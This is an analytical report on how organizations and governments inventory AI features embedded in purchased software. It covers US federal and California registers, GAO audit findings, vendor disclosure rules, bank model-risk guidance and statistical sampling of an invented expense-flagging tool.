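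The three main figures are hard to interpret. The 56% includes only organizations whose respondent knew about embedded AI. The others may have none or may not have noticed it. The true share is probably higher, because Google and Microsoft now build AI into office programs that many companies use. The 44% measures concern among compliance and IT staff, since Optro did not test what ordinary employees knew. The 34% depends on what respondents understood by a formal model inventory. A bank might answer yes because it lists the credit models it built, even if that list omits every AI feature in the software it buys.

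Larridin, another vendor, sells software for measuring AI use and surveyed more than 350 senior leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees. It reports that 38% had a complete inventory of the AI applications in use, a figure similar to Optro's. Larridin's *State of Enterprise AI* (2026) also reports that 92.4% of executives claimed "full visibility", whereas only a quarter of organizations in Optro's survey had comprehensive visibility into employees' AI use. Of the same Larridin executives, 20.7% named employees' unapproved AI use as a main barrier. Larridin's announcement gives an almost identical figure, 92%, as the share of top executives with full confidence in AI's impact, so it is hard to tell what the executives were agreeing to.

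Osterman Research surveyed 750 respondents for AvePoint, a software company. Its report, *The State of AI 2026* (2026), found that the share of organizations that did not know whether employees were using unapproved generative AI tools rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6%. Organizations may have lost track of their employees' tools, or more of them may have realized that they never knew. The question concerned tools that employees bring in themselves, which are easier to ask about than AI features inside approved software.

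Optro and Larridin both benefit if companies worry about AI they cannot see. Optro's May release presented the findings as a reason to adopt AI agents for compliance work, and advertised a company it had just bought that makes them. The figures may still be right, but a sponsor chooses the questions and the headlines, and an online panel is not a random sample of companies. Respondents, on the other hand, may understate the problem, since an audit manager may not want to admit that the company has no inventory. The two vendors' estimates of 34% and 38% make it plausible that most large organizations lack a complete list, but they are too weak to show whether the share is changing.

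### What the US government requires agencies to list

A public register has an advantage over a survey because outsiders can read the entries and look for what is missing. The largest register covers the US federal government. A December 2020 executive order, which Congress later turned into law, requires agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list AI uses that they are developing, testing or running, and those they have retired since the last inventory. The requirement explicitly covers AI embedded in other programs, and it applies whether or not a vendor built the AI. The main exceptions are the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems, and basic and applied research that is not meant to produce a tool for the agency.

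OMB considered it impractical to require a separate inventory entry for every AI feature in commercial software, so it named 20 common uses that an agency can report once for all its offices. These include sorting email, summarizing meetings, drafting documents, booking travel and using AI tools in word processors. Any use that an agency considers "high-impact" still needs its own entry, even if the product is common. The inventory covers more than OMB's purchasing rules, which exempt many of the same products altogether.

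A collective entry records that a use exists, but not necessarily how widespread it is. Some agencies provide more detail, such as the Department of Energy, whose *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* includes a separate list with estimated license counts for each category. Those counts show roughly how many employees could use a feature, but far fewer may use it or know it is there.

### What the federal totals measure

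The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 individual entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase over 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% increase. The 105% figure is based on an earlier, lower count of 1,757 for 2024.

Even the smaller increase overstates the growth in AI use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the government's increase. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency had not greatly changed its use of AI but had started to include research and development projects that it previously left out. Most other agencies also reported more uses than the year before. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the data for Brookings, attributes the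 overall rise to both new uses and better reporting.

The count of high-impact uses also depends on the definition. Under President Biden, agencies had to flag AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced this test with whether the AI serves as the "principal basis" for a decision or action. The flagged share of entries fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, although the number flagged rose from 351 to 445. Agencies placed another 110 uses in a new category for AI that OMB presumes is high-impact but the agency has decided is not.

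Brookings could match more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Agencies kept the high-risk label on 85% of the matched uses that had it in 2024 and removed it from 32, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. For more than half of those 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

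A narrower category lets agencies concentrate their checks on the most serious uses. But an agency can nearly always say that a human made the decision, and hiring experiments suggest that people can follow a biased recommendation almost exactly while making the final choice themselves. By the agency's reasoning, the expense flag would not be the principal basis for refusing a claim, even if the approver refused every claim it marked.

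### What auditors found missing

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the AI inventories of 20 agencies in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The inventories listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five agencies had given comprehensive information on every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI, so registers can also overcount.

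In its March 2026 audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO found at least one problem in 62 of the 126 entries for active AI uses in the agency's internal inventory as of June 2025. More than a quarter of the 126 did not state what benefit the agency expected. The IRS also did not list 43 uses until 2023 or later, although it had begun them before publishing its first inventory in August 2022.

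The best evidence on unnoticed AI in any of these registers comes from their omissions. The IRS pays a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, and ID.me uses AI for this, including biometric identification. The IRS had not listed this use, and officials responsible for the contract told GAO they did not know that ID.me was using AI. The contract did not have to explain how the service checked identities. IRS procurement officials said this is typical, because contracts describe the results an agency wants and may never mention AI.

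Other officials knew about the AI and still left it out. The criminal investigation unit had several AI tools from contractors for gathering online information. Its officials said earlier instructions were unclear about commercial tools and that an entry might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. The IRS has since started adding entries for ID.me and has clarified its policy on contractors' AI.

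GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one use. An IRS model selected tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to choose returns for ordinary audits. The IRS listed these uses in one entry because their goals were similar, while GAO wanted separate entries because the risks could differ. The question also matters for ordinary business software. A single HR program can rank applicants, draft job descriptions and predict which employees will resign, and a register with one line for the program would hide the differences between these uses.

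Some agencies did not publish an inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration had AI uses before 2025 but published its first inventory only in March 2026. SBA officials could not work out why it had not published one earlier, because the responsible staff had left and there was little documentation.

### The missing vendor names

OMB's form includes questions about whether a vendor supplied the system and, if so, which one. In AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, a register compiled from OMB's data, only 115 of the 445 high-impact entries have anything in the vendor field. The figure of 115 is AI Analytics' own count, though its totals of 3,611 uses and 445 high-impact uses match those from Brookings. Brookings found a similar gap across all 3,611 entries, most of which do not explain how the agency developed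 or acquired the system.

Even 115 overstates the number of named vendors. At least 11 of the entries contain only placeholders, such as "AI Service Provider", "Not available" or "Law Enforcement Sensitive (LES)", and one names Python, a programming language. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 high-impact uses, nearly half the total, and named a vendor for almost none of them.

Many of the entries with a blank vendor field probably involve a vendor, although agencies may have built some of the systems themselves. Brookings found that contractors had some part in 63% of the more than 1,600 systems whose entries describe how they were developed, and in 72% of those in full operation. If a fault appeared in the résumé-screening tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement lists, for example, nobody could use the register to find every other agency with the same supplier.

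Agencies also classify the same products differently. Oak Ridge National Laboratory listed Copilot for Microsoft 365 as high-impact, although an agency can report several of its everyday uses, such as drafting and summarizing, together.

The entries contain even less information about safeguards. In AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, agencies report an established appeal process for 16 of the 445 high-impact uses and leave the question blank for 317. This comparison is a little unfair, because OMB requires an answer only for uses in full operation, and some of the 445 are still pilots. Brookings counted only systems in operation and found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information on managing risk. Agencies may have safeguards they did not report, but the public cannot check.

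### California's count of zero

A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to report every year on high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. These systems help make or replace human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those on housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. For the first report, the department asked 204 agencies, and 198 answered. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), none of the 198 used such a system.

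CalMatters (2025), a news organization that covers California's state government, gave two counterexamples to the claim that the state had no high-risk algorithms. The corrections department was scoring prisoners with COMPAS, a program that estimates their needs and risk of reoffending. The employment department had used a Thomson Reuters tool to score unemployment claims for fraud, and paused payments to 1.1 million people around Christmas 2020. About 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. Legislative staff had also estimated that assessing the state's high-risk algorithms would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is hard to explain if there were none.

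Jonathan Porat, the department's chief technology officer, did not argue that these systems fell outside the definition. He said that agencies had to interpret the law themselves and that "I only know what they report back up to us". He added that his department did not know whether or how an agency was using such software, even when the agency had a contract for it. The employment department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the fraud tool, saying the information might help criminals.

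The next report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (June 2026), used the same definition but listed six systems in use. They are COMPAS, two other corrections tools, the Thomson Reuters fraud tool, and two systems at California State University: an exam-monitoring program and Turnitin's detector of AI-written essays. The corrections department had been using COMPAS for at least a decade, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), so the earlier count of zero was a reporting failure.

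The technology department found more this time partly because it questioned agencies about their answers, but it describes interviewing only those that had reported a system. The interviews could remove mistaken entries, and six agencies withdrew seven systems. However, the interviews could not show whether the roughly 165 agencies that had reported nothing were right. An agency that had not noticed a model in its HR software would have answered "none" and not been interviewed.

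Some of the withdrawals were plainly justified, such as those of two Caltrans traffic research systems that make no decisions about individuals. The California Science Center withdrew its camera software because the automated features were turned off and it had no plans to turn them on. This is reasonable, but the center would need to restore the entry if someone turned them on.

The law's list of affected areas also leaves gaps. The technology department notes that the list does not mention tax systems, and the employment department had to add unemployment insurance as a separate category. The only hiring tool in the report is a customized chatbot that one university campus tried for reviewing applications and then abandoned. CalMatters also found nothing in the report about Poppy, the state's AI assistant for employees, or the university's contract for ChatGPT. Those may not meet the definition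 of a high-risk system, so a reader who knows the number of such systems could still know little about the AI that state employees use every day.

### The UK's register

The UK register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, calls for public bodies to publish a record of how each tool works and why they use it. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact with the public directly. The government made it compulsory for its departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025. Given the size of the UK government, the low count probably reflected slow reporting more than little use of AI.

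Whether the invented expense flag has to be listed depends on each register's scope. A US federal agency with such a program would have to list the flag individually, because checking expense claims is not among OMB's 20 common uses. A California agency could probably leave it out, because refusing a hotel bill is unlikely to count as a decision about access to employment. A UK department could leave it out because it affects the department's own staff and not the public. If the same model scored claims for unemployment benefits, all three registers would cover it, but officials could list it only if they knew the software contained it.

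## How organizations find and list embedded features

An organization can list only the AI features it knows about, so building an AI inventory starts with a search. Vendors, administrators and users each know about some of the features that are running. Guidance on how to search comes mostly from professional advice, contract language and official documents. These sources are good evidence of what practitioners recommend and what vendors must provide, but studies that measure how many hidden features each method finds are hard to find.

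### Listing features, not programs

Most companies already keep a software list with one line per program. That works for paying license fees, but one approved program can contain several models that do different work. TechTarget's *How AI leaders can build an AI feature inventory* therefore recommends a separate entry for each feature.

Suppose the invented company's expense program has four AI features, which read the amounts on receipts, flag claims for an approver, answer travel policy questions in a chat window, and draft audit rules for administrators. A single line reading "Expense program: contains AI, medium risk" would hide the differences between them. Employees can correct a misread receipt before they submit the claim, and an administrator can read a drafted rule before turning it on. Flagging a claim delays the employee's reimbursement, and nobody checks the 9,700 claims a month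 that aren't flagged. The features may also run on models from different companies, in which case the line could not name one model for all four.

How finely to divide the list is less obvious. GAO and the IRS disagreed about this when several units used one model to choose tax returns for different kinds of audit. A workable rule is to start a new entry whenever the output, the decision it is used for or the people it affects differ, even if the model is the same. Kevin Schawinski, who runs the AI governance company Modulos, told TechTarget that agents need their own kind of record that covers their permissions, the tools they can use and how much they may do without approval.

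### Seven places to look

Vendors announce many features in their release notes, which are an easy place to start. An administrator who read SAP Concur's notes would have learned about its receipt check before it reached every customer. But release notes cover changes, so they contain little about a model that was already in the program when the company bought it. A vendor may also replace the model behind a feature without mentioning it, or describe a trained model only as "smart matching". Large vendors publish more notes than most administrators can read. Jessica Block, chief AI officer of the consulting firm RGP, suggests having AI read release notes, contracts and usage data, and letting people decide which changes matter.

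The administrator's settings show which features are on in the company's own account. Every setting has to be checked, because a feature may have its own switch. Microsoft, for example, controlled Claude in Excel and PowerPoint with a narrower switch than the main one for Anthropic's models. The settings don't list features that have no switch, and they don't show whether anyone uses a feature that is on.

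Many vendors publish a list of their sub-processors. If OpenAI or Anthropic is on it, an outside model probably handles customers' data, though the list may not show in which feature. Amazon, Google or Microsoft may be there because the vendor rents their servers, uses their models, or both. A vendor that runs its own model, or a freely downloadable one on its own servers, has no new sub-processor to list.

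The contract shows what the vendor has promised, such as whether it may train models on the customer's data or must announce new features. But it is a poor way to find features, as the IRS learned when its contract with ID.me was not required to explain how the company checked identities. An old contract also can't describe features the vendor added later.

Network records show which outside servers employees' computers connect to. They can reveal staff who use chatbots in a browser, browser extensions that send text to a model, and small add-ons that nobody approved. They mostly miss embedded features. When a manager approves an expense report, for example, the manager's browser connects only to the expense vendor's server, which then runs the model or passes the data to another company. The customer's network traffic can therefore look the same before and after the vendor adds a model.

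Asking vendors can uncover a model that does not appear in the customer's own records. A vendor asked "Does your product use AI?" may describe only the chat assistant it advertises. Customers learn more by asking which scores, flags, rankings and filled-in fields come from a trained model, whose model it is and what data it uses. The vendor's salesperson may not know, and the vendor may withhold some details as trade secrets. Even a complete answer can become outdated when the product changes.

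Interviews can reveal how people use a feature's output, which the vendor often cannot know. A recruiter might mention using automatic CV summaries to choose whom to call, which makes a writing aid part of a hiring decision. The interviewer could ask users to open the program and point to everything that neither they nor a colleague typed. Some users will leave out uses that they think are forbidden or too ordinary, as freelancers did in the study by Hwang and colleagues.

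If the expense vendor built the flag itself, included it from the start and gave it no switch, the flag would probably not appear in the release notes, settings, sub-processor list, contract or network records. An approver would show the interviewer the "Policy check" mark but say that it came from a fixed rule. Only the vendor could correct that mistake, and the company would know to ask about the mark only because of the interview. For software that scores or ranks people, interviews followed by questions to the vendor are therefore probably the best use of limited time. For office programs, where vendors add features often and usually announce them, checking release notes and settings should uncover more.

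### One complete entry

The table shows an entry that the invented company might write once the vendor has answered its questions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | Policy check, in the expense program |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable; an IT administrator is the technical contact |
| Purpose | Chooses which expense claims a human approver reviews |
| Data | Receipt image, claim form and the employee's claims from the past 12 months |
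| Underlying model | Vendor's own model, version 4; the vendor sets the threshold |
| Default setting | On for every customer; no switch |
| Who sees the output | Approvers see "Policy check: review"; claimants see "under review" or "paid"; the finance head sees monthly totals |
| Acts alone | Yes for the 9,700 claims a month that the program pays; no for the 300 it sends to an approver |
| Risk level | High: valid claims get refused, and nobody checks paid claims |
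| Last checked | November 16, 2026, against the vendor's written answers |

A manager filling in this form could easily get "acts alone" wrong by answering that an approver decides, which is true of only 3% of claims. The manager could also easily misstate the purpose by copying "detects fraud" from the vendor's brochure, but the model only sorts claims into two groups and cannot establish fraud.

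The data field helps determine whether the EU's high-risk rules cover the feature, since that depends on whether the model evaluates the employee or only the receipt. The legal department could not tell from an entry that listed only "expense data."

The date shows only when someone last compared the entry with the product. Confirming that the flags are right requires an audit.

Practitioners disagree about how long an entry should be. Richa Taldar, who manages AI products at Walmart, would add cost, renewal dates, usage, known risks and measurable results. Allan Dabre, who leads technology compliance and AI risk at PwC, prefers five fields: identification and ownership; purpose and status; data; risk and relevant regulation; and oversight and dates. He would rather keep those current than have a 15-field template that "nobody maintains past month two".

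Dabre's five fields have no obvious place for the underlying model. A company needs that information when a model's maker reports a fault, so that it can find every feature that uses the model. Usage figures are easier to leave out, though Ryan Ries of the cloud company Mission Cloud points out that customers can use them at renewal to avoid paying for features that nobody opened.

### How entries go out of date

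Schawinski told TechTarget that a spreadsheet of AI features "will be fiction within a quarter", because vendors turn features on and off every month. Schawinski's company sells AI governance software, so the remark also promotes its product. The claim is plausible for office programs, though, since Microsoft gave customers only fifteen days' notice of its change to OpenAI models. The entry for a payroll program with two releases a year would go out of date more slowly.

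A company should review its list of embedded features regularly, and also review an entry whenever something happens that is likely to make it wrong. If it only checks the list every 90 days and changes come at random times, it will discover them 45 days late on average.

| Event | Fields that may now be wrong | Who is likely to hear first |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Purpose, data, default setting | IT administrator |
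| Change of model | Underlying model, data, risk level | Privacy staff, if a new sub-processor is involved; otherwise perhaps nobody |
| New use of the output | Purpose, who sees the output, risk level | Manager of the team |
| Acquisition of the vendor, or by the vendor | Underlying model, data, vendor contact | Purchasing department |

The people in the last column may never have seen the inventory, so a company needs a rule that whoever receives such news passes it to the inventory's owner. TechTarget advises making one team accountable for the list and having others contribute what they know. Taldar would also involve representatives of the people a feature affects, who could report, for example, that valid claims now take longer.

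A company can detect some model changes without the vendor's help by counting the software's outputs. If an expense program usually flags about 300 claims a month and then flags 500, either employees' claims or the software has changed, and the company should ask the vendor whether it was the software. This method misses a new model that also flags 300 claims but chooses different ones.

A new use of an existing feature is the hardest event to catch, because the software stays the same and the vendor has nothing to announce. If HR starts using expense flags in disciplinary hearings, for example, an Illinois employer would have to notify its staff. The owner of the entry will learn of the new use only by asking managers what they use the flags for.

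When a software vendor buys another company, its product can gain AI models that the customer's original inventory entry doesn't mention, as happened when Workday bought HiredScore. An organization that buys another firm also takes on that firm's software, with embedded features that the buyer's own inventory omits.

### What vendors must tell customers

The GDPR gives European customers one fairly dependable way to learn when a vendor adds or replaces a sub-processor. Under Article 28, a vendor that processes personal data for a customer needs the customer's written authorization before using a sub-processor. The customer can authorize each one specifically or give a general authorization in advance. With a general authorization, the vendor must tell the customer about any planned changes so that the customer can object.

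Article 28 sets no minimum notice period, so the parties usually set one in the contract. A vendor that offers one hosted product to thousands of customers may be unable to exclude a new sub-processor for just one of them, so a customer who objects may have to accept it or leave. The duty to give notice concerns who receives personal data, not what the software does with it. Under this duty, a vendor must announce a move to another hosting company, but not that it has started scoring employees with its own model.

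Colorado's law will cover part of this gap from January 2027 by requiring developers to report material updates to technology used in consequential decisions. Elsewhere, customers have to rely largely on their contracts. A useful clause would require notice before the vendor adds an AI feature or changes its model, and would keep the feature off until the customer accepts it. It would define an AI feature by its output, so that a vendor cannot avoid giving notice by calling a score "analytics".

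Vendors can reasonably object that they cannot hold back a release for one customer, but if a feature is off by default, they can release it to everyone and let each customer decide when to turn it on. Large customers may obtain a contract clause requiring this default, but a firm with thirty employees usually accepts the vendor's standard terms.

Machine-readable lists could make some of this information easier to use. Software makers already produce a "software bill of materials", a file that lists a program's components so that customers can find those with security flaws. Two common formats for these files, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets. If the expense vendor published such a file with every release, the company could automatically compare it with the previous one and alert the inventory's owner when the model changed. But the file would not show which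 decisions depend on the components it lists. It could also miss a change if the vendor uses another company's model over the internet and that company updates the model without changing its name.

### The health-records rule

Makers of US health-records software have had to disclose far more than most business vendors. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies this software, and hospitals rely on the certification to take part in some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule has required certified software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users 31 facts about the tool.

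ONC calls these facts source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic's essay on the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), they include who built and funded the tool, its intended use, known risks, training data and performance, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Developers must also disclose unsuitable uses and whether the tool relies on demographic data, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association. They must write all this in plain language and put it on the screen or behind a link.

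ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* explains that the duty applies to any predictive tool the developer supplies as part of the certified product, even if another company made it. A developer therefore can't refuse to answer on the grounds that it bought the model from someone else. HTI-1 also requires developers to manage the risks of these tools.

Both requirements are about to end. HHS proposed removing them in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the draft of a rule known as HTI-5. HHS cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The draft would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, but the final rule, which ONC released on October 26, 2026, removes only 14. It still drops the source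 attributes and the risk-management duty completely, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The rule takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

ONC found that clinicians rarely opened the AI disclosures while caring for patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), HHS argues that lighter certification will give developers more time to work on what hospitals need and attract more competitors. HHS expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, so that figure is not an estimate of what the AI disclosures cost.

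A large majority of commenters opposed ONC's plan to remove the disclosures. Some argued that the real readers were the hospital's purchasing, safety and governance teams, who decide whether to turn a tool on. Their argument seems stronger than ONC's. If a doctor ignores 31 facts about a sepsis alert, that is a good reason to take those facts off the screen, but the hospital could still use them in a document. ONC could have dropped the display and kept the duty to supply the facts.

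Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with every model update. A large hospital system may be able to insist on this, but a small clinic using the same software probably can't. HTI-1 had entitled both to the same information. Buyers of HR or expense software, whom HTI-1 never covered, could also use the list as a questionnaire.

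### US federal purchasing

The US government buys enough software to obtain similar information by contract, but its rules leave out most embedded features. In its purchasing memo, OMB also considers vendors that use AI in their own work on a government contract, where the agency may not expect it. An accounting contractor might use a model to sort invoices, for example. OMB tells agencies to decide for each contract whether to require disclosure of such use, so vendors have no general duty to disclose it. Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition*, a law firm's summary, describes a stronger safeguard for systems that an agency buys, under which the contractor would notify the agency before adding an AI feature and wait for the agency to accept it.

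The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, tried to go further. Its draft clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contractors to identify any AI system they used to perform a GSA contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". GSA could also have added the clause to existing contracts, as the law firm Fox Rothschild explains in *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026).

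After strong objections from industry, GSA issued a narrower draft in June. It covers only large language models, the kind behind chatbots, and only when they process government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the draft exempts models embedded in common commercial products and those "incidental to the primary purpose" of the purchase, a phrase GSA did not define. Contractors would not have to disclose source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or trade secrets. The exemptions spare vendors paperwork over minor features such as spelling suggestions, but they apply whether or not a feature affects a decision.

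GSA took comments until August 3, 2026. Among other things, it asked whether the clause deals adequately with foreign-controlled models that could change covertly and affect the government's data or decisions while the contractor stayed the same. Ordinary vendors can also alter an embedded feature without the customer noticing, by changing the model behind an otherwise unchanged product.

With these exemptions, the government's inventory rules can require an agency to list a feature that the vendor doesn't have to disclose. An agency that used the invented expense program would have to list the flag individually. But the program would probably count as a common commercial product, so neither OMB's purchasing requirements nor GSA's draft would make the vendor tell the agency that the flag exists.

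### California's process for incidental purchases

California's purchasing guidelines, first issued in 2024, cover generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or similar content. They distinguish intentional purchases, in which an agency sets out to buy generative AI, from incidental ones, in which it is part of another product or service. Bidders must disclose any generative AI in what they offer, including a subcontractor's, on a standard fact sheet, so the agency can assess the risk before it signs. The state's contract language also requires contractors to report generative AI that they add later.

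California agencies must then record the purchase in FI$Cal, the state's financial system, and begin the item description with "GenAI" so that anyone can search for these transactions. Since January 2025, the technology department has compiled the state's generative AI inventory from the forms in this intake process, and agencies no longer submit their own lists.

This approach catches a feature at the time of purchase, when the agency has the most influence over the vendor. It works less well afterwards, because there is no transaction to label when a feature is added through an update. The agency then depends on the contractor to report it, and a contractor may not think of a new "summarize" button as a change to the contract.

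The process also covers only generative AI. If a California agency used the hypothetical expense program, it would report the chat window that answers travel questions but not the more important model that flags claims and holds up payments. The state's separate register of high-risk systems would probably leave out that model too.

### What the standards and bank regulators ask

The best-known American framework is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", NIST asks organizations to have a way to inventory their AI systems, to resource it according to their risk priorities, and to manage risks from other companies' software and data. NIST does not prescribe the inventory's fields or require one entry per feature, so a company could follow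 this part of the framework by listing programs rather than individual features.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI, and outside auditors can certify that an organization meets it. It calls for organizations to document the resources their AI systems depend on, such as data and tools, to assess the systems' effects on people, and to have a process for dealing with suppliers. But each organization defines the scope of its own management system. An expense vendor could hold a certificate that covers its chat assistant but not its flagging model, so a customer should ask what the certificate covers before relying on it.

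Banks kept inventories of models long before chatbots existed, mainly because errors in credit and trading models can lose them money. In April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The guidance applies to traditional statistical models and other AI models, but a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators expect banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

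The new text is also milder. The 2011 guidance told banks they should keep a comprehensive set of information about their models, whereas the 2026 version describes this as common industry practice. The regulators consider the new guidance most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the announcement from the regulator of national banks, says the regulators will not criticize a bank for failing to follow the guidance. They also planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

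Under the exclusion, a bank that lists only what the guidance covers could lose its entry for an embedded feature because of a software update. Suppose the bank uses the expense program, and the flag comes from a statistical model that calculates a risk score. The guidance covers that model. If the vendor replaces it with a language model that reads each claim and produces the same kind of score, the guidance no longer covers the feature, although the approver sees the same flag and the new model may be harder to check.

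Under the guidance, banks should understand the design, data and performance of the vendor models it covers, and compare their output with real outcomes, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. These practices would suit an expense or HR department just as well.

The regulators want internal auditors to evaluate this work rather than duplicate it. Wamsley (2025), in *AI in Public Sector Procurement*, passes on advice that internal auditors should help build the AI inventory with the IT, data and purchasing teams. Their help is valuable because they know where unrecorded software tends to turn up, but if they write the entries, they will later have to judge their own work. They could avoid this by suggesting where to look and leaving the entries to others.

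### Everything, or only what affects decisions

Some organizations try to list every AI feature, while others list only those that affect decisions about people or money. If a company has 200 programs with four AI features each, and a full check of one feature takes two hours, checking all 800 once a year takes 1,600 hours, close to a full-time job. If 60 of those features score, rank or decide something important, checking only those takes 120 hours.

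The argument for the shorter list is that people will keep it up to date. A list with 740 entries for features like grammar suggestions and meeting summaries could make the expense flag hard to find, and staff who update the list mechanically may pay no more attention to the flag than to a spelling checker. Dabre's warning about long templates applies equally to long lists.

But the company has to find all 800 features before it can tell which 60 matter. The shorter list only saves work on maintenance, and without a record of the rejected features, the next reviewers will have to repeat the search. The list also depends on someone's judgment of what affects a decision, and US agencies have shown how easily an organization can conclude that a human is really deciding. A harmless feature can become important later, as when the recruiter starts choosing candidates from summaries. Features that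 don't affect decisions can also carry risks. If a model's maker loses customers' data, the company needs to know every feature that sent data there, including the meeting summaries.

Bank regulators take a middle position that would suit other organizations. A bank may decide that a model is immaterial, but it should still identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. OMB similarly lets agencies report common uses together.

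In the example, the company could write full entries for the 60 features and a single line for each of the others, giving its name, vendor, model, owner and date. If a short entry takes ten minutes a year to check, the whole list would take about 243 hours a year, roughly twice as long as the selective list and less than a sixth as long as full entries for everything. Ten minutes is enough to confirm that a feature still exists and who makes its model, but not to discover that a recruiter now relies on it, so the company would still have to ask the people who use it.

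## Audits and outside checks of tools in use

An inventory entry records what a feature is for, but not how often the feature is wrong. Measuring that requires comparing its output with the facts, and no single party has everything needed. In the invented expense company, the deployer has the receipts, the vendor has the model, and the claimant sees only a status line.

### Who can check what

Outsiders can see a decision but not how it was made. An employee whose valid hotel bill is refused knows about one error but cannot tell whether such errors are rare. Researchers can collect many such cases or submit matched pairs, such as two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Matched pairs can show that an employer treats two groups differently, but rarely whether a model, a fixed rule or a recruiter was responsible, because the rejection email looks the same in each case.

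The deployer has the claims, the receipts, the flags and the approvers' decisions, so it can check which flags were right. It usually cannot see how the model weighs a claim or how close an unflagged claim came to the threshold.

The vendor can run the model on any input, change one field at a time and compare versions. It can also see patterns across customers. But it depends on customers to report which outputs were right.

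An outside auditor depends on what the client can provide. New York City requires employers to have their hiring tools audited, but most employers lease the software, and neither they nor their auditors typically have direct access to its inner workings or training data (Wright and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). The city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole process around it. The results can differ, since a recruiter may correct a skewed ranking or skip certain names in a fair one.

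### Sampling the claims that nobody flagged

The check that deployers are most likely to skip is a review of the cases their software let through. If a program flags 300 claims, 150 of which are bad, and pays another 50 bad claims without a flag, reopening all 300 flagged claims would uncover none of those 50. The result would be the same whether the program had missed 5 bad claims, and so caught 97% of violations, or missed 500, and so caught 23%.

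The company therefore has to open some of the 9,700 paid claims. A claim picked at random is a good one with probability 9,650/9,700, or about 0.995. The chance that 100 such claims are all good is that probability raised to the power of 100, which is about 0.60. A sample of 100 therefore finds at least one bad claim about 40% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing them all to 5% takes roughly 580 claims. (An auditor who never draws the same claim twice needs slightly fewer, about 563.)

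| Paid claims checked | Chance of finding at least one of the 50 | Bad claims there could still be if the check finds none | Hours, at five minutes a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | About 290 | 8 |
| 300 | 79% | About 95 | 25 |
| 580 | 95% | About 50 | 48 |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | About 30 | 83 |

The third column gives the largest number of bad claims that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean sample. An auditor who checks 100 paid claims and finds nothing wrong has ruled out very little, since 290 bad claims would still produce a clean sample one time in twenty.

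Finding a bad claim proves that some get through, but not how many. If 50 of 9,700 claims were bad, a sample of 580 would contain three on average. But if a sample contained three, the true total could be anywhere from about 10 to about 150, so the model might be catching 94% of violations or only half of them. The company could narrow the range by checking 580 claims every month, provided the vendor does not change the model in the meantime.

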